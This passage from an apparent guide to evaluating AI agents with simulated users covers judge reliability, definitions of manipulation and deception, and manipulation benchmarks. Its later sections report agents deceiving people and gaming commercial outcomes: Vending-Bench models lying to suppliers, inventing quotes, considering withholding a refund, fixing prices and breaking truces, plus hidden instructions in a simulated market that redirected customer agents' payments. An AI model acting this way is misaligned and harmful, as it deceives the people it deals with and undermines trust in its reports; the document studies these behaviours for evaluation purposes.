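A judge rates role fidelity in these studies, so the judge needs checking too. For telecom tasks, Jain and Sandhu could check it without a second judge, because the reference solution lists the changes that the simulated customer must make on their phone. A program compared those lists with the customer's actual tool calls in 658 runs and found 54 runs with a required action missing. In 23 of the 54, the judge had passed the customer on every applicable criterion. In 20, the judge had applied a criterion directly relevant to the missing action and passed the customer on it.

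Some of the 23 may not be grading errors. Customers in τ²-bench have to wait for a request before using a tool, so an action can go undone because the agent never asked for it. But the number is too high to treat a clean grade as proof that the simulated user kept to its role. Counting the missing actions as breaches would change the telecom fidelity scores by .009 to .070 and leave the ranking of the seven models unchanged. The grades therefore seem more useful for choosing a simulated user than for certifying a particular conversation.

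The human check was also limited. One author, who was not blind to the results, read ten tasks from start to finish and reviewed 50 more criteria and judgments. That audit led to two changes in the grading process. Another weakness is that the same model wrote and applied the criteria, so a misreading of an instruction can carry over from the criterion into the grade. Each task was run only once, so gaps of two or three points between models could be chance, though a gap of 15 points over 375 tasks is too large for that.

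Another way to test a judge is to add faults to the simulated user deliberately. Zhou and colleagues introduced ten, such as swapping the user's goal, removing requirements or favouring one agent, and compared each altered run with an unaltered one based on the same session. Sets of measures from three earlier studies detected only five or six of the ten. Groups of users instructed to accept broken work even received better combined scores on these measures than groups without that instruction.

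The measures that Zhou and colleagues then designed detected all ten faults. The test was lenient, because they already knew the faults and counted one as detected if any one measure fell reliably. It is also much easier to detect a shift across many runs than to identify a single bad run. For five faults that affect individual conversations, their best measure scored an unaltered run above an altered one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the altered runs would have kept only 10% of the unaltered ones. A developer who discards every run with a low fidelity score could therefore lose most of the good runs.

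### Customers who are difficult on purpose

A simulated customer can be difficult and still keep to its role. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* adds four kinds of difficult behaviour to an otherwise cooperative customer. Separate components produce each behaviour, a tracker records which facts the customer has conveyed, and another component prevents the conversation from ending too early. The last two columns give the success rates of two agents on τ-bench, in per cent.

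| Behaviour | How the simulator produces it | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | The ordinary customer | 45.5 | 41.4 |
| Asking for unavailable services | A model adds three requests that the agent's tools cannot meet | 41.7 | 36.8 |
| Going off on tangents | A model writes remarks to suit a randomly chosen persona, and complaints if the agent ignores them | 39.5 | 32.3 |
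| Impatience | Anger becomes more likely with each failure or delay, and the customer stays cynical after the first outburst | 45.1 | 37.6 |
| Incomplete messages | A model shortens messages in the style of real chat logs, or the program cuts them off at random | 45.4 | 39.3 |

When the program cuts a message off, the tracker marks the missing facts as unsent, so the customer has to provide them again. Otherwise, the cutoff could make the task impossible to complete.

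Tangents lowered success the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to the cooperative customer across five agents and two benchmarks. Pairs of behaviours lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success more than most single behaviours did, to between 33.8% and 40.9% on τ-bench. Describing the behaviour only in the prompt had less effect. With an impatient customer who went off on tangents, GPT-4.1-mini completed 90.2% of booking tasks when the behaviour came from the prompt alone and 82.9% when the separate components produced it.

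Newer agents can still struggle with some of these customers. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on τ-bench's retail tasks. Its pass^4, the chance that four runs of a task all succeed, was .320 with an ordinary customer, .392 with an emotional one and .144 with one who sent fragments. They also searched for the most difficult customer for each task by rewriting the instructions over 20 trial runs to make the agent fail, which lowered pass^4 to .100.

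To keep the search from producing impossible customers, they penalised any run that failed the test

$$C = C_{\text{info}} \wedge b_{\text{nat}} \wedge b_{\text{cons}} \wedge b_{\text{prog}} \wedge b_{\text{nonrep}} \wedge b_{\text{goal}}.$$

The first term requires the customer to convey everything the agent needs. The others require the customer to be natural, consistent, willing to move forward, not too repetitive, and focused on the goal. Language models judge all six. The search favours runs in which the agent fails and the judge finds no breach, so it can select runs in which the customer broke a requirement and the judge missed it. A person should read a sample of the failures before blaming the agent.

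### Which faults to look for, and which runs to discard

Programmatic checks should run first, since they take little compute and return the same result every time. They can settle some questions and narrow others for a judge.

| Fault | What a program can find | What needs a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or premature ending | A lost connection, or a stop marker in the same message as a required code | Whether the customer had reason to leave |
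| Premature disclosure | The first message containing an exact value, such as a phone number | Whether the agent had already asked for it |
| Missing information | Exact values that never appear | Facts that the customer put in other words |
| Claimed or missing action | The absence of a matching tool call | Whether the customer claimed the action, or the agent asked for it |
| Invented fact | Numbers and codes found nowhere in the role specification or tool results | Everything else |
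| Goal deviation | Changes to the records that no faithful customer would authorise | Who proposed the change, and why the customer agreed |

The judge needs the role specification and the tool logs as well as the conversation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) instructs its judge to grade the simulated customer against the hidden instruction and not to count the agent's mistakes against the customer. Correcting the simulated user's messages before the agent sees them can also reduce bad runs. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), human reviewers found no faults in 97.5% of dialogues with a revision step and 82.5% without one.

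Bogavelli and colleagues first use a program to check that a call ended properly, then have a judge look for faults that could corrupt the final database. They rerun conversations that fail these checks before scoring the agent, and did so in 12.0% of trials. Among 714 runs that the judge flagged, 63.9% had a premature ending and 52.9% a departure from the decision tree, and many had both. Their list of faults doesn't include premature disclosure, which is defensible when the score depends on the database, but a test of how the agent gathers information would need to add it.

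Developers should decide whether to discard a run based only on the customer's conduct, and they should apply the same checks to successes and failures. Checking only the failures, because those raise the question of who was at fault, can inflate the agent's success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, and the customer breaks role in 25 of them, 15 successes and 10 failures. Dropping all 25 leaves 45 successes in 75 runs, which is still 60%. Dropping only the 10 failures leaves 60 successes in 90 runs, or 67%, although the agent is no better. In a safety test, a developer who checks the customer only in runs where the agent lied, and discards those where the customer broke role, will report too few lies.

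Reading only the failed conversations is still useful for repairing a simulator. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) examined 137 failed conversations out of 500 and traced half of the faults to simulated customers who skipped steps, did them out of order or switched to a fallback too soon. But the successful conversations need the same inspection before anyone calculates a rate, so Zheng and colleagues recommend scoring agents on all runs with a fully faithful customer, whether the agent succeeded or failed.

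Rerunning a discarded task is better than dropping it, because otherwise the average gradually loses the tasks that confuse simulated users. Sharma and colleagues retry up to 15 times to collect five valid runs of each task. A faulty filter can still skew the result. In the non-collaborative study, the automatic check rejected 37 of 1,230 runs. Of those, 18 were false alarms, such as failing to match "Wi-Fi" with "internet". In another 10, the customer left out something it would have been unnatural to say, such as a fallback flight when the agent had already booked the first choice. Rerunning these 10 replaces some conversations in which the agent did well immediately. Ten runs in 1,230 have little effect on the average, but a stricter check could remove many more.

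Tests of manipulation need an exception to the usual rules. *EgoBench* (2026) counts it as a fault when the simulated user gives up the original goal because of the agent's inducements or misleading suggestions. That makes sense for shopping tasks, but in a test of manipulation, a user who gives in may be the result the test is meant to detect, and discarding the run would erase it. The role specification should therefore say in advance which choices are open to persuasion, and no run should be discarded because the user gave way on one of them. Developers should also publish the number of discarded runs for each agent, sorted by fault, and the results with those runs included.

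## Defining manipulation before scoring it

A role specification can list which of the customer's choices are open to persuasion, but the developer still has to decide which kinds of persuasion count as manipulation. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which classify ordinary cases differently and require different evidence. A program can check some parts of these definitions against the records, but other parts concern the agent's aims or the customer's beliefs.

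### Four calls to an invented phone company

Consider an invented phone company that tells its agent to retain customers. One customer's record says that cancelling costs $0. His role specification tells him to cancel unless it costs over $50, and it doesn't mention the actual fee, so he has to learn it from the agent. Nothing stops the agent from saying that it costs $200. The call could go in at least four ways:

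- **Outright lie.** The agent looks up the fee, sees $0 and tells the customer that cancelling will cost him $200. He stays.
- **Misleading truth.** The agent says that the company's two-year contracts carry a $200 cancellation fee. They do, but this customer pays month by month. He assumes the fee applies to him and stays.
- **Failed lie.** The agent says that cancelling costs $200. The customer doesn't believe it and cancels, free of charge.
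- **Honest offer.** The agent says that cancelling is free and offers a plan that really is $15 a month cheaper. He takes it and stays.

For the honest offer, the role specification needs an extra line that lets the customer accept a cheaper plan. Otherwise he would break his role by staying. A checker that only counted retained customers would pass every call except the one where the lie failed.

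### Something the agent does, or something that happens to the customer

The first disagreement is over whether a failed lie counts as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation by its process. The manipulator influences someone's decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is the special case in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief. By this definition, a failed lie is still manipulation, because it does "process harm" by trying to subvert the customer's judgment, even though it does no "outcome harm".

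The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on results. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, the Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and one unwanted month of phone service would hardly qualify. Akbulut and colleagues prefer to include the process in the definition, partly because a model's behaviour is what testers can observe reliably before its release.

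The two views lead to two measurements. The *attempt rate* is the share of runs in which the agent tries to manipulate, whether or not it succeeds. The *yield rate* is the share of attempts after which the person does or believes what the agent was aiming for. One can't substitute for the other, because in experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

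### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions of manipulation and finds that they vary along four axes. The paper doesn't endorse a single definition, and it describes problems with using each axis to define manipulation.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour when that behaviour increases its reward in training, so a developer can look for incentives in the reward function. If a phone company's agent earns a point for each customer who stays, and customers stay when they think leaving is expensive, the agent has an incentive to make them think so. But an honest offer that keeps the customer earns the same point, so the incentive doesn't show whether the agent was honest or lied. An agent can also mislead people without an incentive, by imitating sales talk in its training text,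 so the developer has to examine the training data as well.

A system has *intent*, in this paper's sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This excludes an agent that says $200 by accident. There is no agreed test for intent, and some proposed tests need the agent's utility function and its model of the world, which are hard to get from a language model. A more practical suggestion is to change the situation and see whether the agent adapts in a way that keeps its influence over the person.

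*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The log shows whether the agent disclosed that its job was to retain customers. It can't show what the customer had already worked out, and anyone who calls to cancel a phone contract probably expects a sales pitch. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but can't say in general how much a person must be unaware of. Asking people what they noticed is also a problem, because the question itself may prompt them to say they noticed something.

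Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that some manipulation is open. A guilt trip can work on someone who knows exactly what is happening. That seems to me true of an agent that begs a customer not to get it into trouble, and a definition that required concealment would miss that case.

 *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) is more cautious, and describes manipulation as often covert.

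*Harm* is easier to measure with simulated people than with real ones. One proposal that Carroll and colleagues review counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this to real people leads to arguments about what is good for them. The simulated customer's role specification includes what he wants, so a program can confirm that he wanted to leave, that leaving was free and that he still has a contract. This measures harm only against a written instruction, which is enough for the phone company test but wouldn't be for a test about someone's politics.

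### Deception in a causal game

Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli formally defined deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition and turns it into an algorithm. The definition is set in a structural causal game, a diagram whose nodes are chance events, players' decisions and their payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what.

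One example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and either defends or retreats while a target watches. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gains 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating.

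The definition of belief refers only to behaviour. Write $D_T$ for the target's decision, and $D_T[\phi]$ and $D_T[\neg\phi]$ for what it would have decided after observing that a proposition $\phi$ was true or false. The target believes $\phi$ if

$$D_T = D_T[\phi] \quad\text{and}\quad D_T[\phi] \neq D_T[\neg\phi].$$

When a weak signaller defends, the target holds back. It would also hold back if it saw that the signaller was strong, but it would attack if it saw that the signaller was weak. So it falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

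Intention also depends on a hypothetical case. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be content to switch to another policy were that outcome guaranteed. If the target were certain never to attack, a weak signaller would get 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending. It would therefore switch to the honest policy, which implies that it was defending in order to prevent the attack.

With these pieces, a signaller $S$ deceives a target $T$ about $\phi$ if:

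1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision;
2. $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false;
3. $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

(When the paper applies the third clause to the war game, it uses "weak" where the definition requires "strong".) The algorithm checks every possible setting of the game, which is feasible because the games are tiny and the target's policy is fixed.

For the phone company, let $\phi$ be "cancelling costs this customer more than $50". The definition doesn't require the agent's words to be false, so the misleading truth and the lie both count as deception.

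The third clause separates lies from mistakes. Suppose the agent misread the record and would have said $0 had it read it correctly. Its behaviour responds to the fee, so it believes $\phi$ and hasn't deceived anyone. An agent that says $200 whatever the record shows doesn't believe $\phi$, even if it never looked the fee up. A developer can test whether the answer depends on the fee by changing the recorded fee and running the agent again.

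Under the second clause, an agent can lie without its lie counting as deception. A simulated customer might be so agreeable that he stays whether he sees a fee of $0 or $200. His decision doesn't respond to $\phi$, so under this definition he has no belief about it, and the agent's lie isn't deception. A fault in the simulated customer would then make a dishonest agent look better. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) defines a deceptive policy as one that "knowingly installs false belief", so its definition also requires a measure of the victim's belief to identify deception.

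### Beliefs that the agent may not use

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead mark variables such as a person's political beliefs as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for them and that deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. They then train the agent so that it gains nothing by using those variables as a means.

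In a causal diagram with a single decision $A$ and a payoff $U$, the diagram allows an incentive to control a variable $X$ exactly when there is a path $A \to X \to U$. The method removes the arrows through which the agent's action reaches the delicate variables $\mathbf{Z}$. Let $a$ be the action under consideration, $\bar a$ a default action, $\pi$ the agent's expected later behaviour and $\epsilon$ the background chance events. Up to a constant, the agent's objective becomes

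$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon),$$

the payoff from $a$ if the delicate variables had the values they would have had under $\bar a$.

In one of their experiments, an agent is heading for an ice cream. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this same agent takes the short way.

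Suppose the customer's belief about the fee is now marked as delicate, and the default action is to read out the recorded fee. Under that default, he believes that cancelling is free. The agent therefore evaluates its claim of a $200 fee as if he still believed this, so he cancels and the claim earns nothing. The honest offer still earns its point because it works through his opinion of the cheaper plan.

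Much depends on what the developer marks as delicate. If all the customer's beliefs are delicate, the honest offer earns nothing either. Sahbane and colleagues found this problem in a second game, where one player could gain only by informing another. Removing that influence left the player with nothing to learn from. The default value matters too. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest freezing the delicate variable at its present value, but at the start of the call the customer doesn't know the fee, and his instruction doesn't say what to do in that case.

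This method also permits harm as a side effect. An agent rewarded for short calls might not mention whether there is a fee, and the customer might wrongly assume there is one. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation of a recommender system, users' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

### When a language model replaces the belief

Both causal approaches need to represent the customer's beliefs as a step between the agent's message and their decision. The lie and the honest offer differ in what they lead the customer to believe, so they look the same in a diagram that shows only the message affecting the decision and the decision affecting the reward.

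With a programmed user, that belief can be a number that the developer reads or sets. A language model has no such variable.

What the developer can do instead is copy the conversation. Let $a$ be the message that gives the fee as $200, and $a'$ the same message with $0. The effect of the false figure on this customer, at this point in the call, is

$$\Delta = q_\theta(\text{cancels} \mid p, h, a') - q_\theta(\text{cancels} \mid p, h, a),$$

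where $q_\theta$ gives the probability that he goes on to cancel, given the role specification $p$ and the conversation so far $h$, with the agent's later messages held to the same policy. Both copies start from exactly the same state, which is impossible with a real person. Replies are random, so the developer needs many copies to estimate each probability, and the model's weights have to stay the same throughout.

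$\Delta$ shows that the figure changed his decision, but not that he believed it. The customer might have stayed because the model playing him tends to give in when an agent sounds firm. To apply the behavioural definition of belief, we need more copies, in which he sees the fee on his own bill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he cancels in 10 of 100 copies after the agent says $200, in 8 of 100 when his bill shows $200, and in 96 of 100 when it shows $0. Then he treats the agent's word much as he treats the bill. If he instead cancelled in 50 of 100 copies after the agent says $200, we would have to choose a threshold before we could say whether he believed the agent.

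Asking the customer what he believes is another option, and so is examining the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. But there is no agreed function that turns either into a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about facts that the model should know.
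- **Coherence:** it survives rewording, and gives consistent results for a sentence and its negation.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** it guides what the model writes.

Existing methods for detecting falsehood have fallen short. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes, small models trained to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, that were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences, so such a probe could hardly be trusted to distinguish "there is a fee" from "there is no fee".

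The definitions of deception concern what the customer in the conversation believes, but even a good probe for truth might pick up what the model itself represents instead. The model could represent the $200 fee as a probable lie and still write the lines of a customer who falls for it, as a novelist might.

### Whether the simulated customer believes anything

The case for calling these dispositions beliefs starts from dispositionalism, a long-standing philosophical view that to believe something is just to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think or feel, in suitable ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and concludes that almost all of them suggest language agents can have beliefs.

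Beliefs are usually hard to infer from behaviour, because any action could reflect many combinations of belief and desire. The phone company's customer is an easier case because his role specifies what he wants. If he keeps to his role and has no other offer, his staying indicates that he thinks the fee is over $50, but not whether he thinks it is $60 or $200.

A serious objection to attributing settled beliefs to a model is that small changes of wording can make it behave very differently. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) offers two replies. The first is to treat each session as a separate agent with its own beliefs. This works well for a simulated customer, who only needs to be consistent within a call. The second is that a model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe. This would be a problem for a test of manipulation,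 because the customer might agree with the agent without being convinced. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on whether language models have beliefs and desires inconclusive.

By contrast, *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a system can represent the world without believing anything, because beliefs have their own standard of correctness. A belief that the fee is $200 is mistaken if the fee is $0. But a model that writes "I can't afford $200" while playing a trusting customer has played the part correctly. If its output only has to fit the part, the model is acting competently and the apparent false belief isn't a belief.

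There is also evidence that what models say is a poor guide to how they act in a role. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) asked models to predict how the people they were going to play would behave, then compared the predictions with the role-play and found systematic inconsistencies. The models were predicting a character's behavior rather than stating beliefs in character, so the result bears only indirectly on the phone customer, but it is still a reason not to equate a model's answers with its dispositions.

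The dispositional reading seems good enough for scoring an agent. The causal definition of deception depends only on how the customer would act, which developers can test without deciding whether he has a mind. They can report that the agent made him act as though the fee were over $50.

### Applying the definitions

The verdicts below assume that the agent knew the fee and was trying to keep the customer. The four-axes column requires all four at once, which is stricter than anything Carroll and colleagues propose. The last column marks only the customer's belief about the fee as delicate.

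| Call | Manipulative process (Akbulut and colleagues) | All four axes | Deception (Sahbane and colleagues) | Reward under a path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Misleading truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Failed lie | Yes | No, he is no worse off | No, he has no false belief | None |
| Honest offer | No | No, it is open and harmless | No | Full |

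A safety test should count a failed lie against the agent. Otherwise an agent could look more honest because it met a more sceptical customer. Developers who also want to know whether lies work can report that separately, with the evidence each clause requires.

| Clause | Evidence it needs | Where that evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent said is false | The message and the recorded fee | Records and logs, with a judge for anything implied |
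| The agent stands to gain | The reward function and training data | The agent's training |
| The agent doesn't believe what it conveys | Its look-ups, and reruns with a different recorded fee | The agent |
| The agent means to change his decision | Reruns in which he will stay whatever it says | The agent |
| He is unaware of the influence | What the agent disclosed, and what he noticed | Logs for the first, his mind for the second |
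| The message gets round his reasoning | The tactics used, and how he reached his decision | A judge's reading of the log for the first, his mind for the second |
| He has a false belief | His choices in copied conversations, his answers or the model's activations | His mind, by inference |
| The false figure changed his decision | Copies of the call that differ only in the figure | Records and logs |
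| He is worse off | His contract, the fee and his role specification | Records and the role specification |
| The agent gains through a delicate belief | Its reward with that belief held at its default | A variable in a programmed user, his mind in a language model |

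## Scoring manipulation by what the simulated person does

The simplest score for manipulation uses only what the environment records. The developer picks something the simulated person could do that the agent has a reason to bring about, such as paying, saying a particular word, or signing or keeping a contract. The checker counts a run as manipulation if the person does it. For the phone company's customer, it would check whether he still has a contract when the call ends.

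Like any checker's result, this score is exact, takes little compute and needs no judge. It can also catch tactics that nobody thought to list. For example, an agent might keep customers by combining true statements that a reader would find harmless. The number of contracts kept would still go up, while a judge working from a list of manipulative tactics might pass every call.

### A donation and a codeword

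OpenAI created two well-known tests of this kind, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, and reported scores on them when it released new models in 2024 and early 2025. In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist, and a second model plays the "mark", who has $100 and can donate some or all of it. Inspect Evals' *Make Me Pay*, a public version of the test, gives the two models up to 15 turns. It then reports the share of conversations that ended in any donation and the total amount donated.

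The mark receives one of three prompts. The "balanced" mark is careful with money without being especially suspicious. The "guarded" mark knows that the other person will try to deceive it, and has instructions not to give money away for any reason. The "generous" mark aims to give the money away as soon as possible.

A mark prompted to be generous is following instructions when it donates, and may have needed no persuading. If a mark prompted to be guarded donates, it has broken its instructions, either because the con artist was persuasive or because the model playing the mark doesn't keep to its role. OpenAI's original test counted how often each player broke character, which would help distinguish these two causes, but the Inspect version omits that count. By default, the mark can't withdraw from the conversation.

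GPT-4.5 did far better than OpenAI's other available models at persuading GPT-4o, which played the mark, to give it money. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money*, a reposted news story, says that OpenAI attributed this to GPT-4.5's strategy of asking for modest donations. That strategy is sensible when any donation counts as a success. Suppose one con artist gets $2 from each of 60 marks out of 100, and another gets the full $100 from each of 40. The first has the higher success rate but collects only $120, while the second collects $4,000.

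In MakeMeSay, the agent has to get a target model to say a codeword within 30 turns. According to Inspect Evals' *MakeMeSay*, the agent loses if the target never says the word or can identify the codeword. The agent breaks the rules if it says the word first. A program can search the text for the word, but the game also uses a third model as a judge, so the score depends partly on judgment.

OpenAI's report on its o1 model gave success rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 40% for both o1 and o1-mini, based on 32 games with each of 50 codewords. To save time and tokens, the developer of the Inspect version ran only 20 games with GPT-4o, which won 35% of them. That is consistent with OpenAI's figure, but with so few games the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 57%. Those 20 games took almost an hour and 1.7 million tokens, so the conversations can use a lot of time and tokens even when the scoring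 uses little of either.

An agent can win MakeMeSay without lying. If the codeword were "harvest", it could start a pleasant conversation about farming, and some targets would say the word without any steering. Both tests instruct the agent to manipulate, so they measure how well it can manipulate when asked. A low score could mean that the agent is unpersuasive or that it refused to play a con artist.

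These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

### Lies to suppliers and deals with rivals

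Business simulations give the agent an ordinary commercial goal and let it choose the means. In the original version of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and orders stock by email. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using real information about each company. A formula simulates the customers by multiplying an item's normal sales by factors for its price, the day of the week, the weather and the variety on offer. The agent can overcharge these customers but can't lie to them. The score is the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price.

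According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and scores agents only on their money balance after a year. A separate competitive mode, Vending-Bench Arena, gives several agents their own machines and lets them email each other.

Andon Labs, the company that runs these tests, found misconduct that the final balance would not have shown. Claude Opus 4.6 ended its simulated year with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to a newsletter from Inc. During that year, it told a supplier that it was "a loyal customer ordering 500+ units monthly exclusively from you", although it had bought from others. Claude World, a website that summarised the findings, says that the supplier cut its price by 40%. In another run, the model told a customer that it would refund $3.50 and then considered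 keeping the money. Its reasoning, shown in Petersson's (2026) conference talk *Vending-Bench*, changed its decision several times and at one point included a plan to say that the payment had gone through.

Later models also lied and colluded. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 invented a lower quote from a rival distributor to bargain with a supplier. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 had made up competitors' quotes, broken 11 truces and paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending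 competition* (2026) gives its average balance as $11,182, the highest in that contest. In the same contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

| Finding | What the records can show | What someone has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 lied about exclusivity | Its orders from other suppliers, and the lower price | Its claim to buy from only one supplier |
| Opus 4.6 considered keeping a refund | Whether it sent the $3.50 | Its promise to the customer, and its reasons |
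| Fable 5 formed cartels | Its prices, and how many emails it sent | Which emails proposed or accepted a deal |
| GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own price floor | The price it charged | Its proposal of a floor |
| Opus 5 invented quotes | Whether any supplier had sent such a quote | Its claim to have received one |

A checker could do more of this work if promises were recorded in their own fields. For example, if agents had to register a truce through a tool that stored the minimum price and dates, a program could find every breach. But agents could still make informal deals by email, and an agent that wanted to hide a cartel would have good reason to.

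Profit is a poor substitute for these readings. Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in its Arena runs, yet it finished behind Opus 4.8, which accepted some of Fable 5's invitations, and GPT-5.5, which accepted none. Opus 5, however, invented quotes and reached a record balance.

Good conduct doesn't reveal a model's motives either. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the model turned down a price-fixing deal because it was "risky and probably against the rules". It may have meant the rules of the simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Agents in the second version of the test are also instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act under a more careful instruction.

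### Payments with other causes

The supplier that cut its price by 40% might have done so for any customer who asked firmly. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how much the false claim contributed.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which language models represent both the customers and the businesses, and the environment records every payment. Some businesses had descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions to the customer's model. The paper compares these with a control in which the description was honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics. When GPT-4o or one of two small open models acted for the customer, hidden instructions often redirected all payments to the manipulative business.

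Other results from the same market show why a payment alone is weak evidence of persuasion. When several businesses made offers, the customers' models chose the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases. Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions, despite its resistance to manipulation. A business agent that replied quickly would therefore collect more payments from Sonnet 4.5 without persuading it.

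A lack of payments can be just as misleading. Qwen3-14B paid manipulative businesses very little, mostly because it had trouble completing purchases. In some runs it ended the search before paying, and in others it bought too much without a clear basis for choosing. If a checker counted payments, the first kind of confusion could look like resistance and the second like gullibility.

The honest descriptions in this experiment also had no awards or popularity claims. A restaurant with a real Michelin listing might attract more payments than one without, and customers would be right to consider the listing. To isolate the effect of falsehood, the experiment would need another condition in which the restaurant has the same award and the customer's model can verify it.

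### A control agent that has to quote the record

For the phone company, the corresponding control is an agent that can argue for staying but has to quote the customer's record truthfully. It should use the same model as the tested agent, with the same goal and the same simulated customers. The developer can enforce honesty about the figures in three steps:

1. The control agent writes its messages with placeholders for prices and fees, and a program fills them in from the record.
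2. The program rejects any message in which the agent has typed an amount itself.
3. Before the customer decides, the program inserts a sentence stating what it would cost him to cancel.

The last step guards against true but misleading figures, such as the fee for two-year contracts. Even then, the control agent could invent an obstacle that involves no number, such as weeks of paperwork, so someone should read a sample of its calls. A fully scripted control would prevent this, but it would sound less natural, so the comparison would mix the effect of dishonesty with that of fluent conversation.

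The control accounts for honest persuasion, because both agents can offer the cheaper plan and customers who accept it will appear in both sets of results. It also accounts for customers who stay because they are confused, or because the model playing them tends to agree with whoever is speaking, if this happens equally often with both agents.

Scoring whether a customer keeps his contract needs particular care because he keeps it by default. If a call runs out of turns before the agent processes the cancellation, the customer still has his contract, so an agent could raise its score by stalling. The checker should record separately whether the customer withdrew his request, accepted another plan or was still waiting when the call ended.

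### Two hundred calls with each agent

Suppose the developer runs 200 calls with each agent. The customer keeps his contract in 40 calls with the tested agent and in 10 with the control. (These numbers are invented.) The estimated difference is

$$\hat d = \frac{40}{200} - \frac{10}{200} = 0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15,$$

or 15 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between repetitions of the experiment, is

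$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{200} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200}} \approx 0.032.$$

The difference has a 95% interval of about 9 to 21 points, using 1.96 standard errors on either side. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain it.

Without the control, the developer might have reported 40 manipulated customers. The comparison suggests an excess of about 30, although it doesn't show which calls made up that excess. The excess is also a net figure, so if the tested agent's pressure drove away some customers who would have accepted the honest offer, the pressure changed more than 30 decisions.

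The interval assumes that the calls are independent, which they may not be. Suppose each agent's 200 calls were ten repetitions of 20 scenarios, with different scenarios for each agent, and results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would be $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$ times as large, and the interval would widen to about 4 to 26 points. Using the same scenarios for both agents and comparing results scenario by scenario usually recovers some of the lost precision.

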